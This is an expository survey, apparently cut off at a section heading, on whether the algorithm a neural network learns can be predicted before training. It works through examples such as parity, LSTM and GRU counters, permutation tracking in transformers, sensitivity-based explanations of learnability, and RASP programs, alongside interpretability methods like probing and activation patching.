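# Predicting the algorithm a neural network will learn before it is trained

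## What it means to predict a learned mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Developers choose the procedure and the examples, but not the internal steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. These steps are the network's learned mechanism, which is distinct from the input-output function they compute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies such mechanisms, mostly train a network first and then analyze it to find out how it works.

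Some researchers hold that someone who understood neural networks well enough could predict, before training, which algorithm a given architecture will learn from given data. This claim can be tested on simple tasks with exact rules, where it is precise enough to be proved wrong.

Researchers are far from being able to predict a learned mechanism. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely commit to predictions of what a model will do. The main exception is the final loss, the error score that training reduces, which labs forecast from model size and computing budget. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a predictive theory of training is already taking shape, but the theory they describe deals mainly with coarse averages, which are much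 less detailed than an algorithm. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that when a small network learned to add modulo a prime using Fourier transforms, researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect.

### Formal tasks and gradient descent

A formal task is one whose correct outputs follow from an explicit rule. One example is deciding whether brackets balance, as they do in `(())` but not in `)(`. Another is addition modulo a prime, such as 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. A third is predicting the output of a hidden Markov source, a small random machine that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each move. The machine's rule fixes the exact probability of every next symbol.

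Simon and colleagues invite readers to try writing a function that tells dogs from cats by pixel values, which nobody can do. Procedures for matching brackets or computing modular sums are easy to write, and with a little thought anyone can come up with several that all give the right answer. These candidates make the claim testable, because a researcher can inspect the trained network to see which of them, if any, it uses.

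Training needs four ingredients, in Simon and colleagues' list. There is an architecture, which fixes the general form of the function f(x; θ), with x the input and θ all the weights together. There are data. There is a task, in the form of a loss L(θ) that measures how wrong the outputs are. And there is a learning rule, usually some version of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeats one small correction:

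θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L measures how steeply the loss rises with each weight, so subtracting a small multiple of it, set by the learning rate η, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. A random number called the seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different weights.

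Every quantity in this recipe can be measured. According to Simon and colleagues, prediction is hard because the ingredients interact through nonlinear dynamics in a very large number of dimensions.

A further difficulty is that the loss depends only on outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training data get the same loss, however differently they work inside. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) point out in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* that a network trained only on short strings is not penalised for failing on long ones. Yet some networks do achieve length generalisation, meaning they perform correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. If training produces one mechanism rather than another with the same loss, the reason must be the architecture, the starting weights, the data, or the path that gradient descent takes.

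### The parts of a transformer

Most of the cases concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (for a string of digits, one token per digit) and gives each token a vector that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum at each position that every layer reads and adds to.

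A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head assigns shares that sum to one across the positions it can draw on, then adds the corresponding weighted average to the residual stream. A head can give everything to one position or equal shares to all of them. The MLP then applies a nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write each part as "id + f", meaning that the part's output is added to its unchanged input vector. After the last layer, a readout turns the vector into a prediction.

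A transformer has a fixed and usually small number of layers, while its input may run to thousands of tokens. The older recurrent network instead reads one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state, h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t)), so it takes as many sequential steps as there are symbols. The predictions that follow rely heavily on this difference.

### Two ways to find the parity of 1011

The parity of a binary string is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. For example, 1011 has three ones, so its parity is 1.

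One algorithm for finding the parity of 1011 keeps a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. Reading from the left, the bit goes to 1, stays at 1 through the zero, goes back to 0, and finishes at 1. Another algorithm counts the ones, gets 3, and reduces modulo 2, which leaves 1. A third splits the string in half, finds that 10 has parity 1 and 11 has parity 0, and combines those into 1. Flipping and counting give the same answer for every string, so if a network carries out either one perfectly, you can't tell which it uses by testing its answers.

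A network that computes parity by flipping a bit at each 1 has different internal states from one that counts the 1s. The flipping network should be in the same state after 1011 and after 1000, because both strings have an odd number of 1s and it tracks only parity. The counting network would hold a 3 after 1011 and a 1 after 1000, at least until its last step.

A recurrent network is well suited to flipping a bit, and van Rossem and Saxe observed one learning to do it. They trained a network of 100 units on every string up to length 10, and at each stage of training they treated its hidden vectors as the states of an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads symbols. Strings that produced the same vector counted as the same state. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training string, which is close to memorisation. States began to merge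 at about the time the training loss reached zero. Once the automaton had become finite, the network gave correct answers for strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 digits. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged required the same answers on every possible continuation. The ideal machine for this task has two states, but the learned one can keep a few redundant states because those for short strings may never merge. Even in this clean case, the claim that the network learned to flip a bit needs some tolerance about what counts as a match.

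Liu and colleagues show that a transformer needs only one layer to compute parity by counting. Attention adds up the ones, and the MLP takes the sum modulo 2. A head that attends equally to the four digits of 1011 outputs their average, 3/4, which gives a count of 3 if the length is also available. The MLP then has to map the counts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, a zigzag that gains another turn with every extra digit. An MLP that has fitted the zigzag up to 4 has no obvious reason to continue it correctly at 5. Training may therefore fail to produce a transformer that recognises parity at any length, but such a transformer is possible. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) gives explicit weights for one with two layers and two heads per layer. The construction uses the number of ones, and one component of its position vectors alternates between +1 and −1.

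A flipping network should have two clusters of states and represent the running parity after every digit. A counting network should spread its attention evenly and represent a quantity that rises with the number of ones, with the parity appearing only after the MLP.

### How to check a claimed mechanism

Reverse engineering means using a trained network's weights and activations (the values it computes as it runs) to work out the mechanism it learned. Researchers disagree about whether this alone amounts to understanding. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They criticize the field for too often treating hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers do most of this testing with three tools.

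A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can recover the number of ones from the residual stream, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses about cause. Because parity is a function of the count, a powerful enough probe could also compute parity itself and appear to find the running bit in a pure counting network. Researchers therefore tend to prefer linear probes, which can do little more than read off a direction.

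Ablation removes part of a network, typically by setting its output to zero, and measures how much performance drops. If accuracy on parity collapses when one attention head is removed, the network depended on that head. But the collapse doesn't show what the head was computing, and zeroing its output may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, where it can fail for unrelated reasons. If accuracy doesn't drop, the network may still have been using the head, because other parts sometimes compensate for a missing one.

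Activation patching is the most informative of the three, and it can distinguish two algorithms that no test of answers could. The researcher runs the network on one string, copies an internal vector, and pastes it into the same place during a run on another string. Suppose the network is processing 1011 and the pasted vector comes from the second position of a run on 0111. In a flipping network, that vector holds the parity so far. The prefixes 10 and 01 are both odd, so the answer stays at 1. In a counting network, the vector at the second position, before attention has acted, holds only that position's own digit. The paste turns a 0 into a 1, so the count goes from 3 to 4 and the answer becomes 0.

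The usual way to put a number on such a swap applies when the two inputs have different answers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, paste activations from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one and compute

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the gap between the log-probabilities of the clean answer and the corrupted answer. A score near 1 means that the pasted vector restored the clean answer, and a score near 0 means that it made no difference. The score speaks only to what differs between the two inputs. Anything that both have in common stays out of sight.

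Li and colleagues studied a harder task related to parity, tracking the order of a set of objects through a series of reshuffles. They wrote down four algorithms a transformer might use and the pattern of probing and patching results each should produce, then compared trained models with those patterns. The models fell into two groups, each matching a different algorithm, and the results did not support the other two algorithms. In one group, some early attention heads concentrated on the reshuffles of odd parity, as they would need to in a network that counts those reshuffles.

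Li and colleagues stress in that study that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient for an algorithm to be present, so the evidence is better for ruling out candidates than for confirming the one that remains. In some runs, the order of the training data alone determined which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models, an early family of language models from OpenAI, split about evenly between the mechanisms. For a task like that, one can at best predict how often each algorithm will appear across seeds.

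### Four kinds of prediction

Predictions about a learned mechanism differ in how much of it they specify. The four kinds below run from weakest to strongest, each with an invented example about parity.

An exclusion prediction is a prediction that an architecture cannot compute, or will not learn, some kind of solution. For example, a one-layer transformer whose attention reaches back only three positions cannot compute the parity of ten-digit binary strings, because changing the first digit changes the correct answer but cannot affect the output. This argument needs no theory of training. It is harder to show that a network will not learn a solution it could compute, because suitable weights exist and the argument has to show that gradient descent will not find them.

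A generalisation prediction covers where a trained network will succeed or fail, but not how it computes. For example, one might predict that after training on strings of up to 20 digits, a transformer will be nearly perfect at length 20 and no better than chance at length 40, while a recurrent network will be nearly perfect at both. Anyone can check this without examining either network's internals, but several mechanisms could produce the same successes and failures.

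A representation prediction concerns which quantities the network will encode internally and in what geometric arrangement, so testing it requires looking inside the network. For example, one might predict that at the last position, just before the MLP, the residual stream will encode the number of ones along a straight line, with consecutive counts equally spaced. A linear probe can test this, but the prediction could be true even if the network makes no use of the line.

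An algorithm prediction describes the sequence of a network's internal steps in enough detail for a researcher to check each component. For example, it could consist of four claims, each of which can fail separately: one head in the first layer will spread its attention evenly and write the fraction of ones into the residual stream, the MLP after it will compute the parity from that fraction, zeroing any other head will leave accuracy unchanged, and pasting the second position of 0111 into 1011 will flip the answer.

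Strength here means how much a prediction specifies about the learned mechanism, which has little to do with how likely the prediction is to be right. We may be able to prove that a network won't learn a certain algorithm and still know almost nothing about what it will learn, while an ambitious prediction of the algorithm may hold for half the random seeds.

### When the prediction was made

An advance prediction is a statement about the learned mechanism, derived from the architecture, the data and the training method before anyone trains or inspects the network. Biderman and colleagues define predicting training slightly more broadly, to include forecasts made during an unfinished run. Their model of a good prediction is one Darwin made in 1862. After examining an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, he concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with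 a tongue long enough to reach it. The moth was found more than four decades later.

If Darwin had already seen the moth, the same reasoning would have been a retrodiction. For neural networks, a retrodiction means deriving from theory a learned mechanism that researchers have already observed. It can be rigorous and explain a lot, but the theorist knew the answer while choosing the assumptions, and it is hard even for the theorist to say how much that helped.

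A registered prediction has a stated threshold for failure, and researchers publish it in a dated record before the experiment so that others can verify the timing. The threshold matters as much as the date. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a numerical threshold set before the analysis has failed in a specific way, and researchers cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

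Li and Sreedhar (2026) used such thresholds in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained small language models and predicted, from how often the training text supported a grammatical rule, whether a model would still follow the rule at the end of training. They committed every threshold to version control before reading the data it applied to. The threshold for survival was 80% accuracy on test sentences where the rule conflicts with the more common pattern. One run that was predicted to lose the rule finished at 77%, which was close enough to argue over, but because the threshold was already fixed, the rule counted as lost. The same run contradicted a different registered prediction, about an internal measurement, and Li and Sreedhar list that prediction as a failure.

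### What the prediction assumed

Each of the eight cases is listed with its kind, its timing and the assumptions the prediction needed. The assumptions matter as much as the other two, since hardly anybody derives a mechanism from the training recipe alone. To explain why states merge, for example, van Rossem and Saxe replace the recurrent network with arbitrary smooth functions, consider two nearby states at a time, and ignore interactions from shared weights. From this they derive that two states can merge only if they require the same outputs for every continuation in the data, and that mergers need enough data and small enough initial weights. They assume nothing about parity or automata. A theorist could instead assume that the network will count, and predict only where in the residual stream the count will be. That prediction might also come true, but the theorist would have assumed,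 not predicted, that the network counts rather than flips.

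## Predicting counters and state tracking from what an architecture can compute

The safest way to predict something about a learned mechanism is to prove that the architecture can't compute the alternatives. An early example comes from recurrent networks. Theorists proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network can imitate any computer, but the proof needs numbers of infinite precision. It stores a stack of bits in one number and divides that number by four at each push, so 32-bit arithmetic runs out of precision after about 15 pushes. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) studied what recurrent networks can compute under the realistic conditions of finite precision and one update per input symbol. They found a difference in computational power between the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated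 recurrent unit), two designs that practitioners often treated as almost equivalent.

### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU can't

An LSTM carries a memory vector c alongside its hidden state h. For each symbol x(t) it computes a proposed change c̃ and then updates both vectors, component by component:

c̃(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

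The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes each of them from x(t) and h(t−1), with separate weights for each gate. A GRU has two gates, r and z, and no separate memory:

h̃(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U (r(t) · h(t−1)) + b)

h(t) = z(t) · h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) · h̃(t)

A single component of an LSTM's memory can act as a counter. When the forget gate f and the input gate i are both 1, the update is c(t) = c(t−1) + c̃(t). If c̃ is close to +1 for one symbol and close to −1 for another, the component counts up on the first and down on the second. Setting i to 0 while f stays at 1 leaves the count unchanged. All of these values are at the extremes of the activation functions, where large weights push them anyway and small errors in the weights hardly matter.

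In a GRU, the new value is a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. A GRU could still count by moving in small steps inside the range, but it would have to hold its gates at exact intermediate values, and finite precision would limit the number of steps. Weiss and colleagues concluded that an LSTM can count without bound but a GRU cannot.

Counting without bound is an idealisation. A counter in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic stops increasing at about 16.8 million, because adding one no longer changes the number. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) shows that simple recurrent networks with strictly finite precision recognise exactly the same languages as finite-state machines.

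### What the trained counters did

Weiss and colleagues tested the argument on two languages. Each string in the first, aⁿbⁿ, is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in aaabbb. The second, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, adds the same number of c's at the end. No machine with a fixed number of states can recognise either language at every length, but one counter is enough for the first and two for the second. The researchers trained one-layer networks with ten components, using n up to 100 for the first language and up to 50 for the second.

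The LSTM handled aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 256 and aⁿbⁿcⁿ up to n = 100. The GRU began accepting strings with one extra b at n = 39. On random test strings near the boundary of each language, the LSTM scored 100% on aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%.

The activation traces are better evidence about the mechanism. Weiss and colleagues plotted the LSTM's memory as it read a thousand a's and then a thousand b's. The plot clearly shows counting, even though the network misclassifies this string. On the three-letter language, two components count, as in the standard solution, where one counter compares a's with b's and the other compares b's with c's. The GRU's traces are much harder to read. Some of its components may count within a limited range, but they become erratic at around the 1,750th symbol, long after the network has started giving wrong answers.

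The LSTM's counters also drift. Beyond n = 256, the network rejects aⁿbⁿ and instead accepts strings with one extra b, and the discrepancy grows with length. Weiss and colleagues trace this to gates that never quite reach their extreme values, so the counter might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by only 0.98 for each b. After a hundred a's and a hundred b's, the counter would be at 1, and one more b would bring it back to about zero.

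This case combines a prediction about what the GRU could not do with a prediction that individual components of the LSTM would hold the counts. Both assume finite precision and one update per symbol. The LSTM's success was already known, since Weiss and colleagues note that other researchers had reported LSTMs learning these languages in 2001, and the theory appeared in the same paper as the experiments. The GRU also failed much sooner than the proof requires. The proof does not rule out a GRU counting to 39, and the network was trained on examples up to 100. The explanation for the early failure is the looser argument that training has trouble finding and keeping exact intermediate gate values.

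Transformers have no running memory to increment, but attention can compute totals. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on strings of brackets and probed them for the number of brackets still open. Even linear probes recovered this number well, while probes trained on randomised labels stayed near chance. The paper does not claim that the networks use the number.

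### Why reordering five objects should defeat a fixed number of layers

A counter can ignore the order of its inputs, but in many tasks the order matters. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. In this research, the word problem for a group is to find the single operation equivalent to a given sequence of the group's operations. Parity is the word problem for a group with two operations, "flip" and "leave alone". The group S3 contains the 6 ways of reordering three objects, and S5 contains the 120 ways of reordering five.

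A recurrent network can solve any of these problems by storing the current order and updating it. A transformer has only as many rounds of attention as it has layers. For S3 a fixed number is enough, because S3 is also the group of symmetries of a triangle. Each element is a rotation, a flip, or a rotation combined with a flip, and a flip reverses the direction of every rotation that comes after it. A network can therefore handle a sequence of any length in two stages of counting. It first counts the flips before each position, then adds up the rotations modulo 3, changing the sign of each rotation where the flip count is odd.

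Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this using Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem. Every automaton classed as "solvable" breaks down into modular counters and resettable memory cells. A transformer can simulate these components together with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the input's length.

S5 isn't solvable. It contains a group of 60 permutations, called A5, that cannot be broken down into counters in this way. The argument that fixed-depth transformers fail on S5 goes through circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them:

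1. Circuits in a class called TC0 can simulate a transformer of fixed depth, provided its width grows at most polynomially with the input length and the precision of its numbers at most logarithmically. These circuits have a fixed depth too, and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.
2. Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem for S5 is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1, whose circuits have gates with a few inputs each and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length.
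3. A fixed-depth transformer that solved S5 at every length would therefore show that TC0 and NC1 are the same class.

Complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so Liu and colleagues make their theorem conditional on that difference. The theorem gives an unusually far-reaching exclusion prediction because it holds for any training data and any training method. But it only concerns a fixed network, or a family of networks of the same depth, on ever longer inputs, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular twelve-layer transformer can handle a hundred permutations.

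### Composing eight permutations in three layers

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They focus on shortcuts of moderate width, which rules out enormous lookup tables. Their first theorem shows that every finite automaton, including S5, has such a shortcut with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. In these shortcuts, the intermediate layers store combined operations instead of states.

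Take five cups in a row, ABCDE, and eight swaps of neighbouring places: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, 4 with 5, and then the same four again. Someone following the swaps one at a time would need eight steps. A transformer can combine them in pairs:

| After layer | Operations obtained |
|---|---|
| 1 | Move the cup in place 1 to place 3; move the cup in place 3 to place 5; then the same two again |
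| 2 | Move the cup in place 1 to place 5; then the same again |
| 3 | Move the first two cups to the end, keeping their order |

The final row is CDEAB, the same result as making the swaps one by one. The first two layers don't use the position of any cup. The method works because composition is associative, so (ab)(cd) gives the same result as ((ab)c)d.

In a transformer, every position does this at the same time. If h(t, l) is the product that position t holds after layer l, the rule is

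h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)

The eighth position attends one place back in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. The MLP in each layer has to multiply two permutations, which for S5 means learning a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 products. Composing a hundred permutations takes seven layers. *T^2MLR* (2026), a paper on adding recurrence to transformers, calls this scheme the shallowest solution to S5 that transformers are known to be able to learn.

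Liu and colleagues then trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of length 100. The best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on every automaton, including S5 and A5. The more complex groups needed deeper networks, which is consistent with the theory. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy they had gained. Liu and colleagues mostly did not establish which shortcut each network had learned. But in one task, where a marker moves left and right between two walls, they found attention heads that pick out the most recent contact with a wall. Their own construction for that task has heads that do the same.

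They also used the constructions to predict how a network would generalise. A network that computes parity by counting should fail on totals that were rare in training. When they changed the proportion of ones in the test strings, accuracy fell as one would expect if unfamiliar totals were to blame. An LSTM made no errors on the same strings. The prediction was correct, but making it required first assuming that the network counts.

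### Two algorithms for tracking a permutation

The three-layer scheme for eight swaps is the associative algorithm, one of four candidates that Li and colleagues compared with trained models. A second candidate is sequential and composes one permutation per layer. A third works in parallel in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for S3. The fourth, the parity-associative algorithm, first works out whether the final permutation is even or odd, which only requires counting the odd permutations in the input. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining neighbours. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this algorithm.

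To tell the algorithms apart, they changed the first permutation in a sequence and then, at one layer at a time, pasted in vectors from the unchanged run at every position from the start up to some point. They measured how far the pasting had to extend to restore the original answer. In the associative algorithm with eight inputs, the first permutation affects the answer through position 1 before any layer has acted, position 2 after the first layer, position 4 after the second and position 8 after the third. The required distance therefore doubles with each layer, whereas in the sequential algorithm it grows by one position per layer. In the parallel algorithm, the last position contains all the information required for the answer after a few layers, so pasting over only earlier positions in later layers has no effect.

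For the parity-associative algorithm, the result depends on whether the changed and unchanged sequences end in permutations of the same parity. If they do, the reach doubles with each layer as before. If they don't, pasting activations in the later layers can't restore the answer, because the last position has already collected the parity in earlier layers.

Probes should show a corresponding difference between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. In both, the share of positions where a probe can read the current state doubles with each layer, but in the parity-associative algorithm a probe can also read the parity at every position after a few layers.

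Li and colleagues trained models on a million sequences of 100 permutations. For both S3 and S5, the models fell into two groups, associative and parity-associative, and probing and patching always gave the same classification. In the parity-associative models for S3, the six states formed a triangular prism in the network's internal space, with the even permutations on one face and the odd ones on the other. No model showed the sequential or parallel pattern, although weights that implement the parallel algorithm exist for S3.

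The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Which algorithm a model learns is also visible early in training, because associative models improve on parity and the full state together, while parity-associative models first master parity over the whole sequence length.

The algorithm a network learned depended heavily on its architecture and starting weights, but little on its size. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split evenly between the two algorithms in both conditions.

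Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned by first training it on a preliminary task. Models that first learned to output only the parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, even the Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Another preliminary task was to predict the next item in artificial documents made of S3 permutations, where each document favoured some permutations over others. Randomly initialised models trained on this task first always learned the associative algorithm. Uniformly random documents had no such effect.

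Li and colleagues expected that training on short sequences first would steer networks toward the associative algorithm, because parity should be less useful on short sequences. Of five runs, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the other. They had found by experiment how to control the choice, but their one prediction from a hypothesis about why networks choose an algorithm was wrong.

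Liu and colleagues published the associative construction in 2022, more than two years before Li and colleagues found its signature in trained models. But Liu and colleagues offered it as a proof that a shallow solution exists, and said explicitly that they weren't claiming trained networks would match it. So I think theory supplied a candidate in advance but didn't predict the algorithm.

### Making a transformer take one step per layer

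No model learned the sequential algorithm on its own. In informal experiments in 2026, one experimenter tried to get eight-layer transformers to use it, composing six elements of the triangle group one after another. When trained in the standard way, to predict every token, the network never represented the intermediate products above chance level. The final answer appeared by the third layer, too early for six sequential steps. The experimenter took this as a sign that the network had memorised a table of all 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. But the associative algorithm also needs three layers for six elements, so the network may have learned that instead.

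When the network was scored only on its final answer until it was accurate, and then trained by the standard method again, most of the intermediate products appeared in order in successively deeper layers, though the fifth step seemed to work differently. This network lost its accuracy when the vectors were zeroed at the layer where the next step should need them, while the conventionally trained network was unaffected. Even with the changed training, the outcome depended on the seed. Networks that reuse the same weights in every layer learned the sequential algorithm more easily, which makes sense because every layer can then use the same learned step. The ordinary transformer could also represent a sequential solution, but standard training didn't find it.

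### What small transformers get right when they fail

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, studied transformers that never learn the full task. They trained small networks, mostly with four layers, on many groups. After a short stretch at the start of each sequence, accuracy settled at a level that depended on the group. On A4, the group of 12 even permutations of four objects, one model gave the exact answer 24.98% of the time. It placed the answer in the correct class of four permutations 99.96% of the time, but its choice within the class was no better than chance.

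The network tracks only what it can work out without knowing the order of the inputs. Zhang and Li prove that a model which ignores order can recover only the product's class in the largest quotient of the group where order makes no difference. If each class has f members, accuracy should approach 1/f on long sequences. For S5, the classes are the even and odd permutations, with 60 members each, which gives 1/60, or about 1.7%. When the models got the class right, they got the permutation right 1.65% to 1.66% of the time. A5 has only one class, and the models were at chance. The calculation fits no parameters to the data, but it assumes that the network will lose track of order.

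Circuit complexity theory separates the solvable groups, such as S3 and S4, from S5, but these results don't match that division. Zhang and Li's transformers reached 99.26% accuracy on an eight-element group where order never matters, and struggled with S3, S4 and S5 alike. A network trained on S4 for five million updates was reliable for only the first nine permutations.

### Why parity is hard to learn though easy to express

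Parity is commutative and solvable, and explicit transformer weights that compute it are known. Yet transformers often fail to learn it, and those that do tend to fail on longer strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes these failures to how precisely the weights would have to be set.

The argument starts from the sensitivity of a function f with two possible outputs. The sensitivity at a string x is the number of digits whose flipping changes f(x), and the average sensitivity, as_n(f), is the mean over all strings of length n. The average sensitivity of parity is n, since every flip changes the answer. It is 1 for the function that returns the first digit, and it grows like √n for a majority vote, because a single digit only matters when the vote is close.

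An attention head that averages over n positions gives each digit a share of about 1/n. Changing any one digit reverses the parity of a string, so to compute parity the network has to amplify a difference that shrinks as the string gets longer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and so magnifies small differences when the vector's components are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin prove that the weights, this magnification, or both must grow with input length.

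Strong amplification makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness, the mean squared change in output after moving all the weights a small distance in a random direction. For functions with outputs +1 and −1, they show that on long enough inputs, however small the distance,

sharpness ≥ as_n(f)/n − (a term that becomes negligible in wide networks)

For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1. A network that always answered 0 would differ from the correct outputs by the same amount, so on long strings an arbitrarily small disturbance can make the network useless. For the first digit and the majority vote, the bound goes to zero. Weights that compute parity exist, but they are isolated points, and a network whose weights are only close to one will fail on long enough strings.

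The difficulty of parity was already well known, so explaining it was a retrodiction. The claim about sharpness went beyond this known result, and Hahn and Rofin tested it on strings of 4 to 30 digits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. When they tracked sharpness during training on strings of 25 digits, it jumped when the loss fell.

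They list several limits to the theorem. It describes very long inputs and gives no figure for inputs of 20 or 50 digits. It covers transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, whereas in most language models a position can't attend to later ones. It also describes the loss landscape, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent will fail, and some of their own networks did learn parity at length 25.

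The account also explains why transformers do much better when they can write down intermediate results. If the network outputs the parity after each digit and can read its earlier outputs, each step depends only on the previous result and the next digit. Sensitivity then stays constant, and Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured a similar effect in how much training data networks need. To add as many as 20 numbers modulo 5, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote out the running totals after reading the input. It needed about 2 million if it had to give each total immediately after reading the corresponding number, without being able to look back at earlier totals. Recurrent networks did better with the immediate format. They also applied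 what they learned at one length to other lengths, whereas the transformers seemed to learn a separate solution for each length.

### Why expressibility doesn't pick the algorithm

Proofs about what an architecture can compute are the most dependable predictions in this area, but they mostly apply in the limit of long inputs, and trained networks tend to fail on much shorter ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) finds the same gap in much larger models. It sorts state-tracking problems into four levels of difficulty, with S5 in the hardest. None of the pretrained models it tests, including leading commercial ones, robustly solves the level below, which consists of the solvable problems for which fixed-depth solutions exist.

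Sensitivity is a better guide than expressibility to what training will find. It helps explain why transformers fail to learn parity even though they can express it, with a simple program in RASP, a language designed to mirror a transformer's operations. But sensitivity is a property of the input-output function, which is the same whether a network computes parity by flipping a bit or by counting. The theory can therefore predict that parity will be hard to learn, but not which of the two algorithms a successful network will use.

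In their steering experiments, Li and colleagues kept the architecture and the S3 task the same, changed only what the network was trained on beforehand, and got a different algorithm. This is a further problem for deriving the algorithm from the architecture and the task alone.

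## Predicting learned programs with the RASP languages

Parity has a short transformer program that training rarely finds, so a program's existence doesn't show that a transformer will learn it. Several groups have therefore restricted the programming language so that it can express roughly the programs that training does find. If this works, they can predict whether a transformer will learn a task by checking whether the restricted language has a program for it.

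These languages all descend from RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier compared how well LSTMs and GRUs can count, introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021).

### Reversing a five-letter word

A RASP program works on sequences that hold one value for each input position. It starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the position numbers counted from zero. It builds new sequences with three operations:

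- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there.
- `select` compares every position with every other and records which pairs pass a test, such as equality.
- `aggregate` gives each position the average of some value over the positions it selected.

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In its mapping, elementwise operations correspond roughly to MLPs, a `select` followed by an `aggregate` corresponds to an attention head, and a program's sequences of values correspond to the contents of the residual stream.

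Here is a program that reverses a word, run on `crane`:

| Line | Result at the five positions |
|---|---|
| `tokens` | c, r, a, n, e |
| `indices` | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `first = (indices == 0)` | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| `all = select(1, 1, ==)` | every position selects all five |
| `share = aggregate(all, first)` | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| `opposite = 1/share - 1 - indices` | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| `flip = select(indices, opposite, ==)` | 0 selects 4, 1 selects 3, 2 selects 2, 3 selects 1, 4 selects 0 |
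| `reversed = aggregate(flip, tokens)` | e, n, a, r, c |

Most of the program's steps find the length of the word. The first position holds a 1 and the others hold 0, so the average over a five-letter word is one fifth, and the reciprocal of that is 5. The program can then calculate which letter belongs at each position and copy it there.

One can use this program to predict a trained transformer's layers, heads and attention patterns, which comes close to predicting its algorithm. The second `select` needs the result of the first `aggregate`, so the network should need two layers, with one head in each. The first layer's head should attend equally to every position. The second layer's attention pattern should be a diagonal line running from the last letter to the first.

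A RASP program shows that a certain number of layers is enough for a task, but a cleverer program might need fewer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained transformers on several tasks for which they had written programs, and found that RASP helped predict how many layers and heads the networks needed. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the trained attention patterns resembled those in the programs to varying degrees, and for reversal they matched only partly. A network of the predicted size can therefore solve the task while doing at least some of it differently from the program.

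### The conjecture about short programs

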